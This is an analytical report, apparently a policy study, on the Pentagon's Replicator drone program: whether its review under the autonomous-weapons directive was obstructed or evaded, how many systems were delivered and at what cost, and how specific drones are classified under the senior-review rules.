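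She had some reason to think this would work. In 2022 the Pentagon had started a smaller effort, the Competitive Advantage Pathfinder, to clear obstacles for selected programs. It brought fielding forward by two to four years on average, according to Hicks and Sherman. They also say Horowitz helped conceive Replicator and judge whether its goal was technically feasible. So an official who knew the directive as well as anyone was involved before Hicks announced the program.

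Yet the claim that unsafe systems are ineffective covers only some kinds of danger. It holds for a drone that explodes in the launch tube or misses its target. But a drone that hits the right tank nine times in ten and a civilian truck the tenth time might still look effective to a commander who is losing a battle. Attritable weapons widen this gap between safety and effectiveness. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead Indo-Pacific Command, told the DIU conference that officials could accept more risk with Replicator's systems because nobody was aboard. A mistaken attack would still endanger people near the target, though, even if losing the drone itself would cost the Pentagon only money. Paparo seemed to recognize this difference, saying that more offensive operations need more accountability and that humans must oversee systems that take lives.

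Working in parallel has limits too. The final approval depends on test results for the version that troops will receive, so reviewers cannot finish before the testers do, however early they start. Reviewers may also find it harder to reject a weapon they have spent months helping to shape. And Horowitz conceded that getting several under secretaries and the vice chairman to approve a weapon twice is "a huge bureaucratic lift." Early advice leaves these officials with the formal power to refuse, as supporters can point out, but a refusal would have put at risk a deadline that the Deputy Secretary had announced publicly.

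### Evasion and compliance on paper

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic wrote the most detailed criticism of the 2023 directive. Their criticism predates Replicator, so it concerns only the directive. They grant that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having policies for autonomous weapons, but they object that an office can follow those policies without anyone having to show that a weapon is safe enough to use.

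Much of this argument relies on three gaps in the rule: the waiver for urgent need, the undefined "appropriate levels" of human judgment, and the replacement of "ensure" with "sufficient confidence." The group found that "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the 2023 text and never in the 2012 one. The group interprets the testing passage as implying that a system will be robust enough once its makers have carried out the prescribed measures. If that reading is right, completing the procedure counts as proof, whatever the tests find. The reading is a little harsh, since the directive also calls for testers to look for unanticipated behavior. But without a numerical pass mark, each service can decide when it is confident enough.

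Human Rights Watch also found a change in the definition of an "unintended engagement," the kind of failure the directive exists to minimize. In 2012 the term covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target. Since 2023 it has covered force "against" them. If a Plover hits the correct tank and the blast brings down the house next door, the old definition plainly covers the damage to the house, but the new one may not. A Pentagon official told the group that the change was meant to broaden the definition to anything the weapon was not designed to target. The wording supports Human Rights Watch's reading better than the official's. The change matters most for exempt weapons, which also skip the senior review's check on risks to bystanders.

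Human Rights Watch's complaint about the word "control" is weaker. The 2012 directive referred to failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties," and the 2023 version omits the phrase. The official said the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the decision to use it. But the 2023 directive still lists hacking and jamming as causes of failure, so it still addresses captured drones.

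Other critics worry about how far officials could stretch the exemptions. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, pointed to the one for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by attacking only equipment. "The word 'defending' is doing a ton of work," he told Breaking Defense. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies, with an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight without senior approval as long as it did not target humans, even though tanks usually have humans inside. In enemy territory, he argued, almost any weapon could count as defending the machine that carries it. A strict official could refuse to read the exemption so broadly, but the service that wants the weapon is the first to judge whether it applies.

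Kallenborn nonetheless thought that the directive's new working group looked useful. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was more critical and told the outlet that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint." Wareham and Klare in effect agreed that the revision made autonomous weapons easier to approve. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one worries more about the Pentagon moving too slowly or about it being well armed.

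Secrecy makes the loopholes more worrying because outsiders cannot tell whether anyone uses them. Human Rights Watch asked the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to clarify who decides whether a weapon needs one. In March 2024 Public Citizen (2024) and 13 other groups wrote to Austin and Hicks about Replicator itself. Hicks had said that attritable autonomous systems and weapons were "not synonymous," and that such systems had many uses besides delivering weapons. This was accurate but left open whether some of them would be autonomous weapons. The groups asked for a statement that none would be. "This is no place for strategic ambiguity," they wrote, adding that the ambiguity could feed an arms race. They considered swarms especially dangerous because autonomous machines are hard to predict once they are networked.

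A deadline gives officials a motive to use the gaps. A service that has promised drones by August has a reason to call them semi-autonomous, read an exemption generously and settle for a short test. In Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*, William Hartung of the Quincy Institute said that the real question was how new technologies "can be adequately tested before buying them in bulk." He objected that the Pentagon had announced the quantity first, but he did not accuse Replicator of breaking the directive.

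The critics want different remedies. Hartung's argument supports testing before mass purchase, which the directive's supporters could accept. Public Citizen wanted autonomous weapons kept out of Replicator altogether. Human Rights Watch wants limits on waivers and openness about reviews, but it also wants a law and a treaty with outright bans, so even perfect compliance with the directive would not satisfy it.

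Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that the existence of a loophole doesn't show that anyone has used it. A weapon that escapes the senior review must still undergo testing and a legal review. Some changes that look like retreats also have mundane explanations. Human Rights Watch pointed out that "shall" had become "will" throughout, and the official attributed this to the department's style guide. Scharre's experience with the 2012 version also suggests that a vague rule protects nobody if staff cannot work out how to conduct the review.

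On secrecy, Hicks and Sherman write that Chinese and Russian intelligence services were intent on stealing details of new American weapons. Hicks told the reporters in November 2023 that she would be "very clear and transparent with Congress," and that she had already discussed the program in classified sessions. Such sessions can keep information secret while giving it to people with the power to act on it. But secrecy is easier to justify for the names and ranges of drones than for the record of their approval. China would probably learn very little from the number of senior reviews and waivers in a given year, while American voters could see whether anyone was using the process. Without such figures, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a careful program from an evasive one, and critics cannot treat the silence as proof of either.

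### Obstruction, and which process to cut

Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute gave the reformers' case to a House subcommittee in October 2023, less than two months after Hicks's announcement. In *DOD's Replicator Program* (Greenwalt, 2023), he said that such a program could be a "game-changer" but that the Pentagon's culture made success unlikely. His main premise was that the race to get capabilities into service has historically driven military innovation, while the Pentagon rewards compliance with process instead.

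He broke the delay down into steps that begin only after a technology is mature:

| Step | Time, according to Greenwalt |
|---|---|
| Approve a requirement | 2 to 3 years |
| Get the money into a budget | 3 years |
| Choose a company and sign a contract | Almost 2 years |
| Build a production line | 18 to 24 months |

The production line alone could take up Replicator's whole schedule, and the steps before it add another seven to eight years. Greenwalt wanted to shorten those earlier steps to a few months. He told the subcommittee that the effort would "undoubtedly fail" unless the Pentagon took Replicator outside the acquisition and budget rules.

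Most of his remedies concerned money and contracts. The Pentagon could use an existing power to move up to $800 million quickly and notify Congress afterward. It could also use flexible agreements known as "other transactions" to run a prototype competition of a few months and go straight to production. For traditional contracts, he suggested starting work before the final terms were settled and waiving competition where necessary. Replicator used one of the tools he recommended, DIU's commercial solutions opening. He doubted Hicks's promise to rely on existing money, warning that the services might nominate complicated projects they wanted funded, or hide production-ready drones to avoid losing the money behind them.

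Greenwalt's criticism did extend to testing. He accused the testing, technology and auditing offices of "gotcha" oversight that wastes time and helps nobody, and he wanted "naysayers" sidelined temporarily so troops could get new equipment and try it. DOT&E assesses whether a weapon is effective and suitable for operations, but for Replicator, Greenwalt preferred to ask operators whether a system was more useful than what they had before. He argued that because developers never stop changing software, there is no final product to test, so testing should continue for as long as the system is in use.

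Continuous testing makes sense for software that changes every few weeks. The usefulness standard is riskier. Operators can quickly tell if a drone is awkward to launch or loses its video, but rare failures take many trials to find. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong vehicle on average once in 200 flights, with each flight independent. A unit that flies it 50 times has about a 78 percent chance of never seeing the fault. The unit might honestly report that the drone is far more useful than its old one, and the Pentagon might then buy 5,000.

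Greenwalt did not mention the directive or the senior review, so his testimony is not an argument against either. T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the National Defense University, did criticize the weapons review, in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*. He welcomed the directive for allowing autonomous weapons but called its approval process "inherently slow." He thought it lacked any sense of urgency and ignored a moral duty to field such weapons rapidly.

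Hammes based his argument for that duty on the war in Ukraine, where each side jams the other's drones. The jamming and the growing number of drones in the air push both sides toward drones that need no radio link. He argued that a country that goes to war without such weapons will lose more of its people and perhaps the war, and he found it hard to imagine a less ethical choice. But he thought it right to keep autonomous weapons out of missions in which the United States spent days or weeks tracking a single person by drone, because officers had time to consult lawyers. He also thought people remain responsible when weapons are autonomous, since a person still activates the weapon and a commander still answers for its use.

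Pentagon leaders have leaned toward the reformers since 2025. Hegseth titled a July 2025 memo "Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance," and the White House has since ordered a revision of the directive. Yet in 2025 testimony to Congress, which Hicks and Sherman quote, Hegseth also praised Replicator for its "sustained senior leadership focus" and "cross-Departmental collaboration." Hicks credits the same methods, so wanting to move faster did not have to mean rejecting her approach.

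"Cutting process" can therefore mean different things. A faster contract changes when a company gets paid and who could compete. A looser test changes what the Pentagon knows about a weapon before troops receive it. Dropping the senior review changes who must take responsibility for letting software choose targets. One can accept nearly all of Greenwalt's contract proposals and reject what he said about DOT&E. Hicks took many of the contracting shortcuts while publicly keeping the directive, so she is closer to Greenwalt on buying than the labels for their views suggest.

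Greenwalt's figures are a good argument against cutting testing and review. He attributes the seven to eight years before production to requirements, budgets and contracts, and does not list testing or weapons review separately. He may think that testing lengthens the later stages, but he gave no figure for this. The precedents he favors also include the mine-resistant trucks of the 2000s, which used proven technology, so testers had less to discover.

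Hammes named no weapon that the senior review had delayed. His examples of autonomous weapons in American service include sea mines, one of which dates from 1979, but the directive does not apply to sea mines. His examples are evidence that the military can accept autonomous weapons, but they are little evidence of how slow the review is. His moral argument also assumes that the weapons work. A drone that fails under jamming protects nobody, so a duty to field autonomous weapons includes a duty to find out whether they work.

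The reformers have an explanation for the missing examples. An office that expects a long review may never propose an autonomous weapon, or may remove the autonomy without being asked. Troops would then never get the capability, and no weapon would be listed as delayed. Horowitz's remarks about confusion inside the Pentagon lend this some support.

### Where the views part

The disagreement is about five questions on Replicator and what followed. Nobody named here made a forecast on all five, so the table lists the answers each view implies.

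| Question | Coexistence | Evasion | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What slowed delivery? | Late budgets, production limits and immature technology, but not review | Poor vetting, which let in systems that did not work | Rules on requirements, budgets and contracts; for Hammes, weapons review as well |
| Did the senior review apply? | Yes, to every weapon that met the definition, with policy staff involved early | Rarely, because services used definitions, exemptions or waivers to avoid it | It delayed autonomous weapons or discouraged offices from proposing them |
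| Was testing adequate? | Yes; exercises found faults before fielding | No; purchases ran ahead of tests | Operators learned more than formal testers did, and sooner |
| Could outsiders check? | Congress could, in classified sessions | Neither Congress nor the public could confirm that the checks worked | Oversight took time and added little |
| Did the checks last? | Yes, because clear rules help program managers too | No, because they depended on officials' discretion | Yes, because the bureaucracy restores old processes after leaders cut them |

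Every camp can explain a missed deadline, so its cause matters more to the question about delivery than the delay itself. If finished drones sat in a warehouse awaiting approval, Hammes would have the example he lacks. If they were waiting for money, that would support Greenwalt's argument about budgets without strengthening the case against weapons review. Faults found in exercises would be harder to interpret, because they would suggest both that the tests were working and that the Pentagon had chosen some systems too early.

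Hicks told reporters in November 2023 that her measure of success was whether the Pentagon met its delivery goal. That is easy to check for someone with access to the numbers, but it doesn't cover safety or review. Meeting or missing the goal would therefore not show whether Replicator had followed the directive.

A finding that no Replicator weapon went through senior review would also fail to settle the dispute. Supporters of coexistence could say that none needed it, critics that the services had categorized their weapons to avoid it, and reformers that the prospect of review had discouraged offices from pursuing autonomy. Choosing among these explanations would require knowing what each weapon's software could do, how its service meant to use it, and what reasons officials recorded for any exemption.

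Judging the testing requires comparing dates as well as results. Kumar's method allows production and testing to overlap, so an early order alone is not a sign of failure. The critics' case would be stronger if units received weapons for operational use before anyone had tested them under realistic conditions, or if the Pentagon fielded weapons it knew had serious faults. Greenwalt's case would be stronger if troops found important problems that formal testers had missed.

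The camps overlap on outside checks. The Congressional Research Service's list of open issues for Congress includes whether members have enough information to oversee Replicator and whether the program is consistent with the directive. Greenwalt also disliked the secrecy, but because he thought companies would not invest in factories without knowing which drones the Pentagon planned to buy. Classified briefings would answer the concern about Congress if they covered reviews and tests as well as prices and quantities. They would not satisfy Public Citizen, which wanted a public commitment.

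The hardest test for coexistence may be how long the checks last. When a reporter asked Hicks how Replicator's method could survive without constant attention from the top, she answered that "leadership will always matter" and that the right incentives would sustain it. She was talking about innovation, but restraint depends just as much on leadership and incentives. Bringing the policy office in early was a habit of particular officials, and the directive is a department policy that their successors can rewrite. This is one reason Human Rights Watch wants a national law. Greenwalt expected the opposite problem. He testified that Congress gave the Pentagon faster ways to buy weapons in 2016 and 2017, and that officials undermined them by bringing back the old procedures. If he is right about the bureaucracy, new leaders who wanted to loosen testing and review would make slow progress.

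## How many systems were delivered, and what slowed delivery

Replicator almost certainly missed its August 2025 target, but the size of the shortfall isn't public because the Pentagon classifies both the number of systems delivered and the exact target. According to The Washington Times (2025), even some executives whose companies held Replicator contracts never learned the target. Hicks described it publicly as "multiple thousands," which on an ordinary reading means at least 2,000. An official who left the program before the deadline put deliveries in the "hundreds."

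### From the first delivery to the deadline

Deliveries began in May 2024, nine months after Hicks's speech. Breaking Defense's *First Replicator systems delivered to users, Hicks says* (2024) reported that she did not say which systems had arrived, how many or where. C4ISRNet (2024) reported that the systems were going to Indo-Pacific Command. In August 2024 Hicks said that the first units had finished training and that the military was operating the systems "in multiple regions of the world," according to Defense Daily's *First Units Using Initial Replicator Systems Now*.

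For the next year, officials kept saying that the program was on schedule. In a November 2024 release, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) repeated the promise of multiple thousands of systems by August 2025. Robertson (2025), in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, reported that senior officials still expected in January to meet the deadline, largely because of Hicks's personal effort. Hegseth told Congress in June that Replicator had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems, but he did not claim that it had succeeded. DIU was still reporting in August that the program was on track, according to the Belfer Center.

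The best-known public number comes from T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed Replicator 1 at DIU until June 2025. At a Brookings Institution discussion on 21 August 2025, he said that by the time he left, the team had delivered "hundreds of drones to war fighters" and put "thousands more on contract," which were still coming off the assembly line (transcript in *Replicator and Beyond*, Brookings, 2025). *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reported that Allen also thought the goal was on track when he left.

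That optimism is hard to share, given his own figures. "Hundreds" can mean at most 999 systems, or about 77 a month over the 13 months from May 2024 to June 2025. To reach even 2,000 by the end of August, manufacturers would have had to deliver another 1,000 in less than three months, more than four times the earlier pace. Output from a new production line rises steeply once the line works, so Allen may have had a schedule that showed this happening, but nobody has published one.

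After the deadline, a defense official told reporters only that the administration was ensuring the "successful transition of proven Replicator capabilities" to the troops who would use them. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* reports that Pentagon spokespeople declined to confirm any figures.

### Where the count of "hundreds" comes from

Several publications took the figure from the same talk, so it has less independent support than it appears to. The Congressional Research Service attributes it to one former defense official and links to the Brookings event. MeriTalk and Maher also reported Allen's remarks. The Washington Times interviewed a dozen people and concluded that the Pentagon "seems to have fielded only hundreds," but for the number it quotes only the Congressional Research Service.

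Allen may not be the only source for a total in the hundreds. DefenseScoop wrote that several current and former officials had suggested such a total, though it named only Allen. The Belfer Center cites a DIU official for its statement that "hundreds" of Switchblade systems were delivered. If that official meant Switchblades alone, the full total would be higher, since it would also include scout drones and boats.

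Allen was in a good position to know, and a former director has little reason to understate his own results. But he was describing the position in June, and the Congressional Research Service applies his figure to the whole period up to the deadline, which leaves out deliveries from the last weeks. Hicks and Sherman write that they "cannot say for sure" whether companies delivered enough by the end of August, and that the Pentagon may have reached the goal since then. The Pentagon would have had good reason to announce that it had met such a public target, though, and by June 2026 Hicks and Sherman could cite no announcement.

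Delivery also comes before fielding, because a unit must learn to use a weapon before it can count on it in a fight. Allen said "deliver," and he stressed that the drones had gone to the forces and not merely to "some exercise in Indiana." The first units to receive Replicator systems finished training up to three months after deliveries began. A drone that reached its unit in late August 2025 could therefore have met a delivery deadline without being fielded by that date.

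Public evidence of use comes mostly from exercises. Allen described a brigade that had tried the drones in recent maneuvers, and Admiral Paparo, by then head of Indo-Pacific Command, said in December 2025 that his forces were "exercising to it live." Hicks's remark about multiple regions could describe exercises or operations. The safest reading is that the Pentagon had ordered thousands of systems and received hundreds by June 2025, and that units had an unknown and probably smaller number ready for operational use.

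### What a billion dollars could buy

Dividing Replicator's budget by its target gives the average price the goal allowed per system. The last column uses half the budget because Senator Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote in April 2025 that the program had spent $500 million so far. The other half probably didn't arrive until that July.

| Number of systems | Average price with $1 billion | Average price with $500 million |
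|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| 3,000 | $333,000 | $167,000 |
| 5,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |

These averages are rough and could be too high or too low. Replicator also spent money on software, data and experiments, which left less for drones. But the services paid for most of the second tranche themselves, so the billion dollars did not have to cover everything.

Of the systems selected for Replicator, the Switchblade 600 has the most useful public price data. The Army buys it through a program called Low Altitude Stalking and Strike Ordnance (LASSO). For fiscal 2026 the Army requested about $68 million for 294 rounds, 98 fire control units and other items, according to DefenseScoop. That is about $231,000 a round with the other equipment included, or a little under $700,000 for a set of three rounds and one control unit. The Army appears to count such a set as one system,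 because it separately requested nearly $13 million for 19 "production systems", which is about the same price for each.

The previous year's request gives a similar result. The Defense Post reports that the Army wanted 144 "kamikaze drones" and 434 rounds that year, plus 54 control units to fire them, at a total cost of $120.6 million. Dividing the total by the number of rounds gives $278,000 each, or $209,000 if the 144 drones are additional munitions.

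All of these figures overstate the price of the munition alone because they include its control equipment. The Wall Street Journal gave a price of around $100,000. The higher figures are more useful for estimating the cost of equipping a military unit, because soldiers cannot launch a Switchblade without a control unit, which they can reuse.

A Switchblade cost $231,000, so the full $1 billion could have bought 2,000 or 3,000 systems, but not 5,000. With only $500 million, buying 2,000 would have cost $462 million and left almost nothing for boats, long-range weapons or software. Even 1,000 would have taken nearly half of that money and met only half of the lowest possible target. The goal was therefore possible at these prices, but there was little money for anything expensive while the second $500 million was missing.

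These high prices also weaken the cost-exchange argument. A defender who fires a $1 million missile at a $231,000 round spends a little over four times as much as the attacker, compared with 20 times as much for a $50,000 drone. Aditi Kumar, who had left DIU early that year, told the Brookings audience that American drones still cost about $150,000 to $200,000 when the Pentagon should be aiming for $10,000 to $50,000. A billion dollars would buy 20,000 drones at $50,000 each.

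### Why deliveries lagged

Limited production capacity is the best-documented cause of slow delivery. Kumar recalled that AeroVironment was still making Switchblades "in the single digits" when they were first considered for Replicator, though she did not say over what period. The Army signed a contract worth nearly $1 billion for the Switchblade 600 and the smaller Switchblade 300 in August 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The deadline was then 12 months away, and Greenwalt had told Congress to allow 18 to 24 months to build a production line. AeroVironment already had a line but needed a much bigger one.

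Hicks and Sherman cite reports that high winds and wildfires in Southern California shut down some of AeroVironment's manufacturing and supply operations in early 2025. Sources for The Washington Times also mentioned the fires, but Hicks and Sherman note that AeroVironment was only one of several suppliers.

The Army's fiscal 2026 budget text, which the contracting database HigherGov reproduces, requests Switchblade-type systems partly "to complete the directed requirement," the urgent order behind the 2024 contract. It schedules deliveries of the new rounds from October 2026, so the Army expected the work to continue at least until then. The order also served Army needs outside Replicator, and some of the new rounds were to replace ones that troops had already used, so not every late round was meant for Replicator. Still, the budget text is an official document with a date, while most of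 the other explanations come from anonymous people with a side to defend.

Parts shortages probably slowed delivery less than assembly did. Allen worried about batteries, because China and Malaysia process most of the minerals in them. But Kumar thought Replicator's quantities, though ambitious, were too small to test American supply chains the way an order for hundreds of thousands of systems would.

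#### Systems that were not ready

Replicator's leaders knowingly chose some systems that might not arrive in time. Kumar said they combined designs they could scale quickly with "bets" on new firms' novel designs, which might not reach hundreds or thousands of units within two years. She thought a wider industrial base was worth the risk, and acknowledged that some bets had not achieved everything they needed to by the deadline.

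A September 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation was harsher. According to Responsible Statecraft's summary, some systems were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when the Pentagon selected them, and others were unreliable, or too expensive or too slow to make in the numbers needed.

People involved disagree about who was responsible. Some of The Washington Times's sources blamed DIU for favoring newcomers whose products were still prototypes, while some of the Journal's sources blamed the services for pushing to buy systems that were not ready. Both could be right, because the services nominated existing systems and DIU ran competitions for new ones. On either account, the problem was the choice of systems, which came well before any final weapons review.

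#### Software for many makers' drones

Kumar said she wished she had thought about software earlier. When Hicks promised multiple thousands of systems, "we all went to hardware," but controlling the machines together proved harder. She said the difficulty jumps once a group has more than about 30 systems, and making different types cooperate is harder still. Allen's team spent about six months just gathering scattered test and operational data into a few places where developers could use it.

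The Journal likewise found that the Pentagon had struggled to obtain software that could command large numbers of different drones. This is a serious failing in a program intended to use drones in swarms, but it does little to explain the low count, since drones such as the Switchblade could go to troops without the software.

#### Late money and new leaders

Hicks and Sherman attributed more of the delay to Congress, which passed the 2024 defense appropriation six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. But Kumar said the team had not seen the budget as the constraint, and she gave Congress "a lot of credit" for flexible funds that could pay for development or production. The accounts are consistent if Kumar meant the total funding and Hicks and Sherman meant when it arrived. Money from a law enacted in July 2025 could hardly have produced finished drones by August.

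But Allen said that thousands of systems were already on contract when he left in June, before that law passed, so a lack of orders was not the immediate problem in the last months. Late funding had caused delays earlier, because companies had to wait longer before they could safely hire workers and expand their production lines.

For the same reason, the change of administration can explain only part of the delay. One former defense official told The Washington Times that the Trump administration had treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" because it was a Biden-era program. Hegseth's public praise in June suggests otherwise, as do the photographs Allen recalled seeing of Hegseth looking at Replicator drones in Poland. Another former official said that the services cut their purchases during the transition and that DIU had to buy drones itself to compensate. Lower purchases in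 early 2025 would mostly have reduced deliveries after the August deadline, since drones due by then were generally on order already. Losing Hicks's attention could still have slowed delivery, because officials said the schedule depended heavily on it.

Quarrels within the Pentagon, which Replicator had set out to overcome, also slowed delivery. The Washington Times described turf wars between DIU and the services, and some of its sources said the Pentagon's buying process made it very hard to go from contract award to fielding in the time Hicks had allowed. The Belfer Center's list of the program's four main challenges includes resistance from the services and the difficulty of moving budget money. These accounts fit Greenwalt's warning about budgets and contracts fairly well.

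### Whether review or testing held anything up

Allen, Kumar, Hicks and Sherman, and the two newspaper investigations explain the slow deliveries in different ways, but none names the senior review as a cause or describes a finished weapon waiting for senior officials to approve it. Hammes argues that weapons review is inherently slow, but there is still no example of this from Replicator. A service might have removed a feature in advance to avoid the review, which would leave no visible delay, but nobody has reported such a case either.

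Kumar came closest to blaming the rule when the moderator asked whether several imagined capabilities, such as a net of drones over Seoul that shoots down North Korean artillery shells, were achievable within five to ten years. She answered that the technology was feasible and that the slowest part would be organizational: testing quickly, working through "the autonomy policy directive," and deciding where human judgment belongs. Her answer supports the view that review could slow future weapons, but she was not explaining what had happened to Replicator.

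The main complaint about testing is that there was too little, not too much. The Journal's sources said that DIU had not tested enough before it bought, and Responsible Statecraft also cites a lack of vetting. The Belfer Center does list "Testing Facilities, Ranges, and Simulators" among its four challenges. A shortage of places to test could slow a program, but the remedy would be more test ranges, not fewer tests.

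Hicks and Sherman mention one official check that took longer than planned. The Pentagon had to write a guide to which facts about Replicator were secret, but it discovered that DIU had never had the authority to classify information, so another office had to issue the guide. This and reviews of the companies' cybersecurity delayed the public announcement of the first systems until May 2024, though nothing in their account suggests that the drones themselves were delayed as a result.

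### "Mission accomplished" and the faster buying process

Hicks had promised to field multiple thousands of systems, and drones still on an assembly line have not been fielded. Allen said he counted the results as "a win and sort of mission accomplished," but that is not accurate for the delivery goal.

Allen made a better argument with the story of an Army brigade commander who visited the Replicator office in May 2025. When the commander took over the brigade a year earlier, it had no modern drones. Replicator supplied it with Switchblade 600s and with Ghost-X and C-100 reconnaissance drones, which were some of its most lethal equipment in exercises. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen said the program took many units "from zero to one," and he thought ground forces needed about ten times what it had delivered.

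Other defenders say the real aim was a faster way of buying. This had been one of Hicks's two aims from the beginning. It should be judged separately, and the obvious test is whether the Pentagon used the process again.

Hicks's method partly outlasted Replicator 1. Hicks and Grady used the same steering group to identify candidate problems for Replicator 2, Austin chose defense against drones from among them, and the first purchase under that name followed in January 2026. Allen said the services had become comfortable with DIU's fast competitions and with suppliers they would once have ignored. He expected them to run the equivalent of "five or six" Replicators with money from the July 2025 law. Kumar cited smaller gains, such as a standard way to help young companies meet cybersecurity rules. Hicks and Sherman estimate, from their own reading of the budget lines, that the law put $4 billion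 to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems that Replicator 1 bought. That money shows that the Pentagon wants more drones, but not that it has kept Hicks's method.

In November, the Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator had not served as a template for Hegseth's buying reforms. It called the program "one of many case studies" of how the department used to go around its own system, a practice the reforms were meant to make unnecessary. Hegseth's staff had a political reason to play down a Biden-era program, and Hicks has a personal reason to credit it with wide influence. But organizational changes give the denial some support. By late 2025, the steering group appeared to have been pushed aside, and the whole portfolio had moved from DIU to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), within US Special Operations Command.

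Some former officials told The Washington Times that Replicator existed to show every service a quicker way to buy, and that moving it to Special Operations Command would put it out of their reach. Others said it was always going to leave DIU. Defense One (2026) described the change as an advantage, because Replicator had sat "precariously" in DIU as a pilot program, while DAWG was gaining more permanent backing. DAWG also focused more on software than hardware, which suggests that officials had learned Kumar's lesson.

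The Pentagon kept Replicator's unfinished orders and many of its contracting tools but ended the regular meetings in which the most senior officials cleared obstacles for one program. Hicks had credited that arrangement with Replicator's speed. Kumar and Allen both doubted that it could be copied widely. Asked how many Replicators the department could run at once, Kumar said that "the constraint is still human leadership," and Allen pointed out that a deputy secretary doesn't have time to direct 50 programs in person.

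## Whether Replicator's systems needed the senior review

No one who explained Replicator's slow deliveries blamed the senior review. The simplest reason would be that its weapons never needed that review. The Pentagon has not said how it classified any Replicator system, but most of the named systems have public descriptions detailed enough to apply the directive's flow chart to them.

| System | What is public about it | Did it need the senior review? |
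|---|---|---|
| Ghost-X and C-100 | Scout drones | No, unless a unit arms them and lets software pick targets |
| Dive-LD (reported, not confirmed) | Undersea vehicle | No, if unarmed |
| Switchblade 600 | Loitering munition; the operator picks the target | No |
| Altius-600 | Loitering munition; the operator reportedly makes the final decision | No, if the Marine Corps intends to use it only that way |
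| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Test aircraft that can carry weapons | Not for experiments; unclear for an armed production version |
| Coordination software | Prototypes to direct many drones at once | Not as a prototype; later, it depends on who picks the targets |
| Long-range strike weapons and some boats | Classified | Unknown |

### Scouts, undersea vehicles and a test aircraft

The official release from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command lists only reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition missions for the Army's Ghost-X and C-100 drones, although Army Times' *Pentagon announces new batch of drones for Replicator program* (2024) described them as versatile weapons. Finding a target for someone else to hit does not make a drone a weapon. According to the release, soldiers can also change the drones' payloads quickly. If a unit replaced a sensor with a small bomb, the drone would come under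 the directive, but it would still be exempt from the senior review as long as an operator chose every target.

The same reasoning applies to the Dive-LD. The November 2024 release names no undersea vehicle, and some uncrewed maritime systems remain secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of those carried weapons.

The Enterprise Test Vehicle is harder to classify. General Jim Slife, then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, said it would help in "demonstrating various options for weapon employment." Test flights need no senior review, even with a live warhead, but the Pentagon also planned to mass-produce some of the prototypes. Army Times reported a range requirement of 500 nautical miles, which gives an enemy many chances to jam the radio link, but distance alone does not make a weapon autonomous. If an operator enters the coordinates of a particular fuel depot before launch, the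 operator has selected the target, even if nobody can contact the weapon again. If the weapon instead searches for any ship of a certain class, its software selects the target, and the Air Force would need senior approval before fielding it.

### The Switchblade and the Altius

Of the armed systems, the Switchblade 600 would most clearly be exempt from the senior review. According to Just Security, operators of earlier versions flew the drone themselves until the final dive. The guidance system could keep pursuing a chosen target if the link failed. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, and its definition of them expressly includes this kind of terminal guidance. New software could make later versions subject to the review.

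It is less clear whether the Altius needed the review. Shephard Media's *Second tranche of UAVs for Replicator programme announced* (2024) identifies the model as the Altius-600M, a loitering munition. Just Security reports that Altius drones can recognize and track targets by themselves and hunt in coordinated groups when they run on Lattice, a software platform from their maker, Anduril. Anduril has advertised the Altius as having an "operator on the loop," meaning a supervisor who can intervene but does not have to approve each attack. If the Marine Corps used it that way for strikes, it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The directive exempts such weapons from senior review only when they are used for certain kinds of defense, so the Marine Corps would have to submit the Altius for review.

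Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, which Just Security cites, that an operator must decide whether the Altius attacks or aborts. Just Security concludes that forces reportedly use the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, although it is capable of more autonomy. It attributes the limit to both the system's design and its operating procedures. A military service can change procedures more easily than a design, so it matters how much the limit depends on each.

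This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the Switchblade. The interview took place before the Pentagon announced the Altius as a Replicator system, and the Marine Corps, not Anduril, decides how Marines will use it. General Eric Smith, the Marine commandant, said that Replicator was helping Marines "experiment" with such weapons, and an Altius used only in experiments would not count as fielded. But the same release promised fielding as well as experiments, so experimental use cannot explain every case. The Altius was still most likely exempt, but only because of an intended use that the Marine Corps has not described publicly.

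### When jamming cuts the link

Radio jamming is the hardest case for these classifications. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz told the podcast host Schneider that some Ukrainian weapons can now use an onboard library of permitted targets to complete the last kilometer after jamming cuts the link. He called this an "absolute necessity" for militaries that fight under heavy jamming.

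Suppose the Army buys the invented Plover with only confirm mode. If jamming cuts the link after an operator has marked a tank, the Plover continues its dive but is still semi-autonomous, because the operator selected that tank.

Suppose the jamming starts earlier, while the Plover is circling and before the operator has marked anything. With the original software, the drone flies home and the Army has wasted a sortie. The company offers an update that makes the Plover search the area after 30 seconds without a signal, compare each vehicle it sees with its target library, and dive on the first tank of a given model.

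The update makes the Plover an autonomous weapon because the software now selects the target. The Department of Defense directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The operator launched the drone and may have approved the library, but a library lists types of target, and a model of tank is not a specific group of targets. After activation, the software selects which tank to hit without the operator's involvement.

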